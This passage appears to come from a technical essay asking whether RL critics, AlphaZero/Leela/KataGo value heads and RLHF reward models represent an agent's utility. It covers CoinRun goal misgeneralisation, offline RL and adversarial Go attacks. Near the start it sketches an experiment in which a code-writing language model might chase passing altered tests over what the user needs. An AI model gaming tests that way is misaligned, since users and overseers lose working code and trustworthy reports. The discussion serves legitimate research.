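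A deployed DQN agent, by contrast, would switch to action 0 at once if someone edited its estimates from (0.2, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.2). The causal test would therefore label $\hat{Q}(A)$ as the utility of the part that selects the action. But this part adapts only to the estimates, which are another part of the same agent, and not to the environment. If someone swapped the real probabilities and left the estimates alone, the agent would keep choosing action 1.

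A network can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed, as the recurrent network did when it changed levers after a few zero rewards. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that systems adapt to different degrees and at different speeds, and that language models can learn some things from their prompts. Whether a deployed language model counts as an agent may therefore depend on whether an experimenter lets it find out about a change.

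An experimenter can therefore also look for the model's utility without retraining it. Suppose a language model writes programs and tries to make them pass a set of tests. The experimenter could convince it that the test results will not affect anything else, such as whether the program is useful or anyone approves of it, and then change what a program must do to pass. If the model still adapts its programs to the new tests, passing the tests meets the causal definition of a utility, at least among the variables in the experiment. If it ignores the new tests and writes a program that does what the user needs, passing the tests was only a means to something else. The result would be the same whether or not the developers had kept the critic, and the utility found could differ from anything the critic had learned to predict.

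## What happens when the policy and its critic disagree?

A policy and its critic train on the same experience, so they usually seem to agree in familiar situations. Testing whether they agree elsewhere requires a situation that training didn't cover. Langosco and colleagues built one from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

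CoinRun generates a new layout for every level. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. The researchers trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

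Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, a term they took from Rohin Shah and colleagues. It differs from a failure of capability, where an agent in a new environment gets stuck or runs into a buzzsaw. Here the agent's skills carry over, but it uses them for something other than the reward. Formally, the agent must earn low reward in the new environment and still look more like a reward-seeking agent than a "device" with no objective. (The definition doesn't say how low the reward must be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.)

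Goal misgeneralisation requires training that is varied enough to teach real skills and a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. Many real tasks meet both conditions. It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. In one experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test of behaviour on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, which sounds respectable until one compares it with a policy that picks at random between three ways of moving right. That policy got the coin in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from its skill at avoiding hazards. (Two of the researchers work for a company, Aligned AI, and the paper promotes a proprietary algorithm, but these two figures don't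 depend on it.)

### What the critic responds to

The critic might have valued the coin all along while the actor ignored it. To check, Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The researchers also made attribution maps, which show how much the critic's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps were otherwise hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the critic's estimate, and the researchers relied only on the size of each effect, not its direction. They concede that the coin may still affect the critic's output somewhat. The 950 images are better evidence because they allow a direct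 comparison of that output with and without a coin.

A critic that responds to the wall can still forecast very well in training, where every level ends with both a wall and a coin. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. Suppose a critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both critics would be right in every training level. In a level with the coin moved to the middle, the first would add 1 point when the coin came into view and the second would add 3.

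Their own agent played an earlier version of CoinRun, and its critic's estimate was roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted by 0.999 per step. Coins usually raised this estimate, but these were levels where the coin was in its usual place. When an agent was trained on only 100 levels, its critic's estimate rose smoothly throughout a level, as if it had memorised how many steps were left. This agent finished 99.96% of its training levels and about 62% of new ones. Memorising how long each level takes is a good way to forecast reward in those levels, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the agent wanted time to pass.

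Hilton and colleagues also found moments when the critic was wrong. Once, its estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because it mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because it mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw. Neither error affected what the agent did. A single step is too short to prove much, but the design of the network explains why such errors need not change the agent's actions. Its last layer has ten outputs, one for the value and nine for the possible actions. Deleting the value output after training would leave the probability of every action unchanged.

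The policy's and the critic's outputs both depend on the layers below them, so changing those layers can affect both. Hilton and colleagues looked for features that affected the critic's estimate, found one that detected buzzsaws, and edited the weights so that later layers could no longer use it. The share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while most other failures stayed about as rare as before. The critic therefore helped identify what the policy uses. But because the edit changed the input to both, it doesn't show that the policy uses the critic's estimate.

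### Walking through the wall

The results so far are compatible with an actor and critic that share the goal of reaching the end of the level. When Armstrong and colleagues' agent reached the wall, it kept jumping against it even though the coin was clearly visible behind the agent. An agent would do this whether its goal was to be at the wall or to keep moving right.

Langosco and colleagues separated these two possibilities by making the wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training. The agent then walked through the wall and kept going, as it did in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

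The researchers conclude that the actor's objective is to move right, while the critic assigns high value to being at the wall. They argue that an actor following the critic's values would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. They describe the actor's objective as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", since the wall was already the critic's proxy for the coin.

The disagreement is more surprising given how much this actor had learned from its critic. With the training settings $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward that arrives 35 steps after an action has a weight of only about 0.16 in that action's advantage. The advantage depends mostly on the critic's estimates for the states in between.

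An agent can be right to leave the state with the highest value. In the maze with one key and one chest, $V$ was 1 when the agent held the key and 0 once it had opened the chest, yet opening the chest was the right thing to do. Similarly, at the end of a CoinRun training level, the estimate should be highest just before the agent touches the coin, and the agent should then step forward and touch it. Stepping right from the highest-valued state is therefore not a sign that the policy and critic disagree.

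The agent's failure to come back is better evidence. It had earned nothing beyond the wall, and going back would presumably have raised the critic's estimate. But the agent has no memory and sees one frame at a time, so it could not detect that the reward had not come.

The far side of the wall was also new to both networks. In training, the level ended when the agent touched the coin, so the agent had never walked through the wall or seen what lay behind it. The actor may have kept going right because that had nearly always worked, and the critic's lower estimates may have been arbitrary. A fairer test would put an ordinary-looking stretch of level behind the wall.

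Even if the actor has a consistent rule, that rule may be a habit, such as "press right unless something is in the way", that mentions no outcome, rather than the goal "get as far right as possible". The goal and the habit both predict 114 walks out of 114. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain the agent's behaviour in CoinRun. Their calculation for telling agents from "devices" could in principle help, but they only carried it out in a small grid.

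How much the experiment counts against the critic depends on which explanation is right. If the actor wants to go right and the critic assigns the wall a high value, then the critic's score is not the agent's utility. If the actor has only a habit, there may be no utility for the critic to match. If the critic valued the wall because it wrongly predicted a coin nearby, the error is no evidence that anything in the system wanted walls. That last explanation is the least damaging to the critic, but it treats the estimate as a prediction rather than a ranking of outcomes. On any of these explanations, someone who used the critic's estimates as a utility would have wrongly predicted every time that the agent would turn back.

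All of this evidence comes from one team's experiments on one game. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no replications of the 950-image test or the wall test.

### Would a correct critic have helped?

Langosco and colleagues add that the actor could still misgeneralise even if the critic had learned the true value function. This is possible because a separate critic in PPO affects the actor only through the advantages it helps to compute, and PPO computes those only for states that the agent visits in training.

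Imagine one critic that tracks the coin and another that tracks the wall. As long as the coin is always next to the wall, they produce the same estimates, and therefore the same advantages and the same updates to the actor. An actor trained with the coin-tracking critic would ignore a displaced coin just as readily. The two critics would disagree only in levels with a displaced coin, and training contains none. (The argument is less exact for Langosco and colleagues' own agent, whose actor and critic shared their early layers. Training the critic there also changed the features that the actor received.)

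Changing the levels works better. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much less likely to run past it in the test levels. An agent that ignores the coin loses reward in those training levels, so the training data for both the actor and the critic shows that the coin matters. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the cheese lay within a region near the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large.

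Armstrong and colleagues' proprietary algorithm also relies on levels with displaced coins. It used unrewarded images from 50 such levels to find two reward functions that fit the training levels, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person picked the second, and the agent then trained on it for another 100,000 steps in levels with displaced coins. Its success rate rose to 71.70%. The policy did follow a learned score here, but only after training on it in levels where the coin was away from the end.

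*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes a more general approach. It trains agents to minimise regret, the gap between the best possible return and their own, and finds less goal misgeneralisation in grid worlds than with ordinary training. It also scores simulated mice on a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually was. The mice that missed the cheese were still good at reaching the corner. These results describe the policies' behaviour, so they don't show whether the critics had also learned to value the corner.

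### One value function, several policies

In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their disagreement. Offline reinforcement learning makes their effects easier to separate. An offline agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, so researchers can finish training a value function and then use it to train several policies.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, did this in 15,488 runs across eight environments. They compared three ways to get a policy from $Q$. The first, advantage-weighted regression, imitates the recorded actions but gives each one a weight of

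$$e^{\alpha\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

so that it copies good actions more than bad ones. Another method, DDPG+BC, moves the policy's actions uphill on $Q$, as DDPG does, but penalises it for straying from the recorded actions. The remaining one samples several actions from a policy that imitates the data and takes whichever has the highest $Q$.

Suppose the record contains torques of 0.2 and 0.6 for a robot's joint, and three methods use the same critic, whose $Q$ keeps rising up to a torque of 1. Weighted imitation will settle close to 0.6 but never above it. Sampling will also usually pick a torque near 0.6, because the imitator rarely proposes anything higher. DDPG+BC can go past 0.6 until the penalty stops it.

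The difference can be large. In each row below, all three methods used the same kind of value function, and each score is an average over datasets of different sizes:

| Task (how the value function learned) | Weighted imitation | DDPG+BC | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker (IQL) | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Simulated cheetah (SARSA) | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Kitchen tasks (IQL) | 80 | 86 | 75 |
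| Large maze, four-legged robot (IQL) | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm, from images (IQL) | 23 | 20 | 14 |

DDPG+BC was at least as good as weighted imitation in 15 of the 16 settings that Park and colleagues tried. The choice of method often mattered more than how the value function was trained. No one could have told from the walker's critic alone whether the agent would score 99 or 191.

The methods also differ in whether the scale of the critic's values matters. If someone doubles every $Q$ and $V$, sampling picks the same action as before. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this holds for any change that keeps the actions in the same order. Under weighted imitation with $\alpha = 1$, however, an action whose advantage was 1 higher than another's goes from 2.7 times the other's weight to 7.4 times. In DDPG+BC, doubling halves the weight on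 staying close to the data, relative to $Q$. Doubling a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, by contrast, changes none of a person's choices. Engineers can undo the effect by adjusting $\alpha$, which confirms that the critic alone doesn't determine the strength of the agent's preferences.

To find where the policies went wrong, Park and colleagues then took agents trained offline on six tasks, let them continue to learn by acting, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the agents improved only in the states they reached by their own actions. Their error stayed flat on states from the original dataset, whether or not they had trained on them. The policies had apparently learned about as much as they could about familiar states, and their performance depended mostly on unfamiliar ones.

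The critic could often help there. Park and colleagues froze $Q$ and added one line of code that adjusts each action before the agent takes it:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

This nudges the action in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest, and $\beta$ sets the size of the nudge. It improved performance on many of the eight tasks tested. $Q$ evidently contained useful information about new states that was missing from the policy. In CoinRun, by contrast, following the critic more closely would have taken the agent back to the wall.

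The extra line, added after training, also determines whether the critic helps choose actions. On its own, the finished policy doesn't use $Q$, as in DDPG, but adding the line makes $Q$ part of every action choice, as in DQN, without changing either network's weights.

Following the critic more closely is also risky. In a two-step toy problem from *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SAC's critic overrated actions it had little data about. The policy still learned to behave correctly, partly because it rarely sampled those actions despite the critic's preference for them. When the policy was more random, the errors compounded and the critic's estimates kept rising.

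### Why actors and critics notice different things

An actor and a critic need different information even when both are perfect. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent earns a reward for accepting a good part or rejecting a defective one, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part.

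Suppose the reward is 1 and there is no discounting. A perfect agent can expect to earn 10 with ten parts left and 3 with three left, whether or not the current part is defective. The critic therefore needs only the number of parts left, while the actor's choice depends only on whether the current part is defective. An actor that received only the critic's ideal summary of the scene couldn't tell good parts from defective ones. Its best policy would be to reject every part, so that the episode doesn't end early.

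Garcin and colleagues used Procgen, a set of 16 games, to test whether real networks specialise like this. They compared PPO agents whose actor and critic shared their inner layers with agents whose actor and critic had separate ones, and estimated how much information each set of layers carried. A separate critic's layers carried 35% more information than shared layers about which level the agent was in, while a separate actor's carried 20% less. Information about the action the agent had just taken was 23% higher in the separate actor than in shared layers, and 48% lower in the separate critic.

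Information about the level helps a critic, because some levels offer more reward than others, but it encourages memorisation in an actor. Garcin and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse an agent can do in new levels, and that limit gets looser as the actor carries more information about the level. The actor and critic therefore benefit from relying on different features, so they are likely to go wrong in different ways. This can happen even when they share layers, as Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic did when they disagreed.

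A more accurate critic can make the policy worse. Some extra training tasks for the critic improved its forecasts but biased the actor's updates, which can keep the policy from becoming optimal. The critic also tended to steer the agent towards collecting experiences that suited the critic's own forecasting.

This influence also explains an odd result. The separate critic carried 41% more information about the return than the shared layers did, but the separate actor also carried 37% more, even though it wasn't trained to predict returns. Garcin and colleagues found that the game images these agents encountered contained more information about the return, while the fraction of it that the actor extracted had not changed significantly. A researcher who finds value information inside a policy therefore can't assume that the policy has learned to judge how well things are going, because it may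 just be reaching situations where the images reveal more about the return.

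## Does an AlphaZero-style value network hold the player's utility?

AlphaZero and the programs modelled on it offer the strongest case for treating a value estimate as a utility, because they use their value heads to choose every move, in competition as well as in training. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, would have played the same way if its value output had been deleted after training.

One objection to $V$ also doesn't apply to board games. In the maze, $V$ fell to 0 once the agent had opened the chest, because $V$ leaves out reward already earned. Chess gives no reward until the game ends, so $V$ has no earlier reward to leave out. The value head's estimate $v$ is also on the same scale as the result it predicts.

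### How the search chooses a move

AlphaZero uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. For every move $a$ from a position $s$, the program stores a prior probability $P(s,a)$ from the policy head, the number of visits $N(s,a)$, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions it has evaluated beyond that move. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, break each round of the search into these steps:

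1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then does the same from the next position, until it reaches one that it has not evaluated.
2. The network evaluates this position once. Its move probabilities become the priors for the moves available there, and $v$ estimates the result.
3. The program passes $v$ back along the path, updating $N$ and $Q$ for every move on it. The sign changes at each step, because what is good for White is bad for Black.

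The score in the first step is

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N}$$

Here $Q$, $P$ and $N$ belong to the move being scored, $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of visits to all moves from $s$, and $c$ controls how much the program explores.

Suppose there are only two legal moves, and the program has visited each of them once. Move A has a prior of 0.8 and a value of 0. Move B has a prior of 0.2 and a value of 0.5. With $c = 1$, the scores are

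$$\text{A: } 0 + 0.8 \times \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 0.57, \qquad \text{B: } 0.5 + 0.2 \times \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 0.64$$

The program searches B next, even though the policy head gave A four times the probability. Each visit to a move shrinks the part of its score that comes from the prior, while $Q$ keeps its full weight. If the two values stay at 0 and 0.5, the visits divide as follows:

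| Total visits | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 800 | 44 | 756 |

When the search ends, the program chooses each move with a probability that depends on its visits:

$$\pi(a|s) \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, the program would play B about 94.5% of the time after 800 visits. As $\tau$ approaches 0, it always plays the most visited move, which is B. Either way, the value head has reversed the policy head's ranking of the moves. Editing the value head's output would change the program's moves at once, as editing $\hat{Q}$ would in DQN.

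However, the value head doesn't supply every number in the search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. When its search reaches a checkmate, a stalemate or another draw under the rules, it uses the exact result instead of the network's forecast, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The engine therefore bases its choice of move on a mixture of forecasts and actual results.

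### Two heads, one loss function

Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{T} \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the final result, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the list of search probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. No term contains both $v$ and $\mathbf{p}$, so the loss has no separate penalty for giving a winning move a probability of 0.9 while predicting that the player will lose.

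The heads do affect each other indirectly. The search uses $v$ to produce $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the moves it chooses lead to $z$. The two heads get consistent targets for positions that come up in thousands of games, but no targets for positions that never come up.

The value head can influence its own training target. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a training run in which the program could resign in 80% of its games, and did so when $v$ implied an expected score of 5% or less. If $v$ was wrongly that low, the program still resigned and recorded a loss. The other 20% of games continued to the end, so training could correct such mistakes.

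### When the two heads contradict each other

Grupen and colleagues looked for contradictions in three solved games (tic-tac-toe, four-by-four tic-tac-toe, and Connect Four), where they could compare $v$ with the result under perfect play.

Ordinary tic-tac-toe has few enough positions to check them all. Grupen and colleagues found that AlphaZero quickly learned to play perfectly, but its value head made serious mistakes. They measured each mistake as the squared difference between $v$ and the correct result. An error above 1 means $v$ has the wrong sign, and an error above 3.5 means it confidently predicts a loss in a won position, or a win in a lost one. Both kinds of error were common. In some positions, the policy head picked the winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

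A value head predicts the results of self-play, which includes mistakes and exploratory moves, so its predictions could reasonably differ from the results of perfect play. But if the program picks a winning move, it will probably win, so a value head that predicts a loss in that position is wrong even about the program's own play.

The errors were largest in positions that appeared rarely or never in training. The average generalisation error was 1.44, whereas a value head that output 0 for every position would never have an error above 1.

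The value head also assigned different values to rotated or mirrored versions of the same board. If $v$ were the player's utility, the player would care whether it won on the left side of the board or the right. A much simpler explanation is that the value head had learned about one version and not the other.

Search hid both problems, probably because the program used 25 rounds of search in tic-tac-toe, which can often reach the end of a game that is nearly over. The rules then provide the correct result, whatever the value head predicted earlier.

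To put a number on the conflict, Grupen and colleagues turned the value head into a policy of its own. If $s'_a$ is the position after move $a$, and $v$ is the value to the player who made the move, this policy is

$$\pi_v(a|s) = \frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}$$

They then measured how far the program's usual policy $\pi_p$, which comes from the search probabilities, differed from $\pi_v$:

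$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_p \,\|\, \pi_v) = \sum_a \pi_p(a|s) \log \frac{\pi_p(a|s)}{\pi_v(a|s)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart.

The larger games have too many positions to check one by one. Grupen and colleagues reached neglected positions by making a trained program play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move it rated least likely. They collected endgame positions where the squared error was above 1 and used them to test a modified training method.

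During training, the modified program sometimes chooses its move with $\pi_v$ instead of $\pi_p$, so it has to be able to play by its value head. It also compares its value for each position with its values for rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped versions, and adds to the training data the version whose value differs most.

| Game | Positions | KL divergence, AlphaZero | KL divergence, modified | Squared error, AlphaZero | Squared error, modified |
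|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 1.41 | 0.327 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 0.975 | 0.425 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

The conflict fell by 76% in four-by-four tic-tac-toe and by 56.5% in Connect Four. The value errors also fell by about half, although they were still worse on average than a constant answer of 0 would have been. (These are positions that the researchers selected because AlphaZero misjudged them, so the errors across all positions would be smaller.)

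The KL figures are less informative than they look, because two perfect heads would not score 0. Since $v$ lies between −1 and 1, $\pi_v$ never makes one move more than about 7.4 times as likely as another. In a Connect Four position where one of the seven columns wins and the rest lose, a perfect value head gives the winning column a probability of only 0.55. A policy that always chose that column would have a KL divergence of 0.59, more than the modified program's average of 0.425.

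This may explain an odd result from ordinary tic-tac-toe. Another version of AlphaZero started its training games from random positions, so its training covered the whole game. Its value head made no errors above 3, but its measured conflict was higher than ordinary AlphaZero's. Grupen and colleagues conclude that accurate values can be inconsistent with the policy, but the measure would also produce this result if both heads were right. The positions where the program picks a winning move and predicts a loss are better evidence of a real contradiction.

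### What do the estimates respond to?

McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network encodes concepts that human chess players use, such as material, king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They took some of the definitions from the hand-written evaluation function of an older version of Stockfish, and added 116 of their own for concepts such as forks and pins.

For each concept, they trained linear probes on the activations of every layer at many stages of the network's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. As controls, they trained probes to predict the concept from the raw board, and others to predict random numbers instead of the concept. The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the inner layers than from the board, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to them.

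They also tried to predict the value head's output from sets of these concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor. King safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

What counted as a win stayed the same throughout AlphaZero's training, so the value head's shift from pieces toward king safety looks like learning about how to win. A beginner who stops grabbing every pawn usually still wants to win, but has learned that extra pawns don't help much if the king is about to be mated. If $v$ were AlphaZero's utility, the shift would instead mean that the program first wanted pieces and later wanted a safe king.

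The probes can't prove this, because McGrath and colleagues measured only correlation. A concept can predict $v$ even if the network doesn't use it to calculate $v$. King safety, for example, could correlate with some other, unnamed feature that the network does use.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for such unnamed features. The researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero's network and kept those they could teach to another AI system and that differed from what human games contain. Four top grandmasters then studied puzzles that illustrated the concepts. The researchers found that AlphaZero and human players differ in their objectives as well as their knowledge. They describe AlphaZero as trained to evaluate positions accurately, assuming optimal play.

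That description is slightly overstated, because $z$ comes from AlphaZero's own games, which are not optimal. Experiments by Sandmann and colleagues show how much this matters for Leela, whose value head estimates how a position will turn out under Leela's own kind of play.

### Leela's forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues studied a Leela network with 15 layers and about 95 million weights. For chess puzzles with one clearly best move, they worked out which move the policy head would prefer if the network ended after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

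The network still represented later moves of the solution, and blocking the information about them often made the correct first move less likely, so the network had not simply guessed well in the middle layers. Some of this information travels through attention heads, which carry information between squares. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) had identified four further heads, and two of them also passed this information on in forgotten puzzles. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues broke Leela's computation into smaller parts and found pathways that correspond to recognisable tactical ideas.

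Sandmann and colleagues trace the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. The solutions to 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. When they altered the activations at a late layer so that the policy gave less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The value head's estimates seemed to conflict with this caution. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher probability of winning after the correct move than after the policy head's top-ranked move. This could suggest that the value head represents the player's real preference and the policy head does not reflect it.

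In forgotten puzzles, however, the value head predicted the win only after the correct move. It gave an average win probability of 21.6% in the original position and 75.6% after the move. For solved puzzles, the figures were 63.0% and 88.6%.

Sandmann and colleagues explain this by noting that $V$ is an average over the moves the policy might play. They averaged the value head's win probabilities after each legal move, weighting each by the policy head's probability of playing that move, and got 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gave directly. More than half of the 23.0% came from the correct move, which the policy head would have played 16.9% of the time. The value head's estimate was therefore about right for a player that would usually miss the win.

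But Leela normally uses search as well as its policy head. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates its training games, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move. A player that chose the correct move 93.1% of the time, and won 75.6% of the games in which it did, would win about 70% of all these games. The value head's 21.6% is therefore far too low as a forecast for the complete engine, even though the value head is part of that engine and was trained on games the engine played with search.

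The engine largely recovers with search. Under its ordinary settings, it found the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with 8 nodes of search, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048. It recovers because the values become more accurate once the search has tried the move. The training search failed to favour the correct move in only 49 puzzles. In most of these, it failed because the value head also rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search spent few visits there.

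### Confident losses at Go

Far more search did not make up for some of the errors in the value head of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to exploit KataGo. These opponents could see its network's outputs but not its weights, and could only play legal moves.

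The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the computer-Go rules its developers had set. Those rules didn't count some of KataGo's territory because the opponent had stones there, which human players would normally agree to remove. A hard-coded restriction on passing stopped this attack completely.

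A second opponent, which amateurs could beat, exploited a deeper weakness in KataGo. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured them. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

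Wang and colleagues report that in these games KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, even though it was losing. Its estimate then dropped sharply, often just one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swung back and forth before settling on a loss.

The weakness extended beyond one sequence of moves. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method by studying the games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. Other strong Go programs had the same weakness.

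In December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a later network that searched only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of games against the retrained program when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% when it searched 100,000.

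In February 2024, the developer of KataGo added more positions from attacks to KataGo's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new opponent, which used a larger ring, still won 56% of games against a later version searching 65,536 positions per move. The attacks had become less effective, but even after the added training, KataGo did not evaluate rings of stones correctly in general.

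In these games, KataGo's value head rated its positions almost as highly as possible until shortly before the end. If the value head held KataGo's utility, KataGo would have been getting nearly everything it wanted until then. Once the capture was close, the same weights gave a very low value. A wrong prediction of how the game would end explains this drop much better than a sudden change in what KataGo wanted.

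### Is it a utility or a forecast?

The claim that the value network is the player's utility has more support than the same claim about the critic in any ordinary actor-critic system. The value estimate ranks positions, helps choose moves and is part of the deployed program. It also explains choices that the rules of the game can't. For example, KataGo built its fatal rings because its value estimates for them were wrong, which nobody could have predicted from the rule that the player with more territory wins.

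The rival claim is that the utility is the result of the game, as the rules define it, and that $v$ is a fallible forecast of that result. In Jeffrey's theory, a stage before an outcome has its own desirability, so both claims can seem right as long as the forecast is accurate. They imply different utilities when the forecast and the result conflict.

The search is designed to favour the game's result when it conflicts with $v$. Suppose $v$ is −0.5 for a position in which the player can give checkmate. Once the search tries the mating move, it records +1, and further visits raise the average until the engine prefers that move. Even when the search doesn't reach the end of a game, it corrects early estimates by averaging in later ones. This makes sense if early estimates are evidence about how the game will end, but would make little sense if each estimate measured how much the player wanted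 to be in that position.

Training also moves a wrong $v$ towards the game's result and never changes the result to fit $v$, except in the limited case where the program resigns.

The forecast view is therefore better supported, but "the result under the rules" isn't quite the whole utility. Leela has a third head that estimates how many moves remain, and its search can use this estimate to favor quicker wins. Leela's designers added this small preference, which is in neither the rules of chess nor the value head. Under the engine's default settings, it can change a move's score by at most 0.0345.

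The view also applies only to the network combined with search. Leela's policy head can play strong chess by itself, without using the value head or the exact results of finished games. Its caution about sacrifices then affects its moves directly. Training rewarded winning, but the policy head's choice of a move need not refer to the result.

Changing the rules would distinguish the two claims more clearly. Suppose someone edited Leela's search so that giving checkmate lost the game, but left the network unchanged. The engine would avoid giving checkmate whenever its search reached one. Earlier in the game, it would still head for positions that used to lead to checkmate, because $v$ would still predict results under the old rules. More self-play would train the value head to predict results under the new rules. Without that training, the old value head would be a better guide to the engine's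 opening moves than the new rules.

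## Is a reward model the utility of the language model trained on it?

AlphaZero's value head predicts the result of a chess game, as defined by the rules. When developers train a language model on human feedback, the reward model takes the place of those rules. Its scores don't change with the policy, so it is a more natural candidate for a utility function than a critic. But the scores contain less information than a utility function would, and even a perfectly trained language model doesn't choose its answers based on them alone.

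### What comparisons reveal

Ouyang and colleagues turned gaps between scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

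A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer. For a pair in which the judge chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, training minimises the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is 0.31 if the winner is ahead by 1 and 1.31 if it is behind by 1.

Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function of the prompt:

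$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

A reward model can have a different arbitrary additive constant for each prompt, whereas a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has the same constant for every outcome. So if a reward model gives 3 to a sonnet written for one prompt and 1 to an explanation of compound interest written for another, the scores don't show that the sonnet is the better outcome. This doesn't matter while the language model only chooses between answers to a given prompt, but an agent that could influence which requests it receives would need to compare outcomes across prompts.

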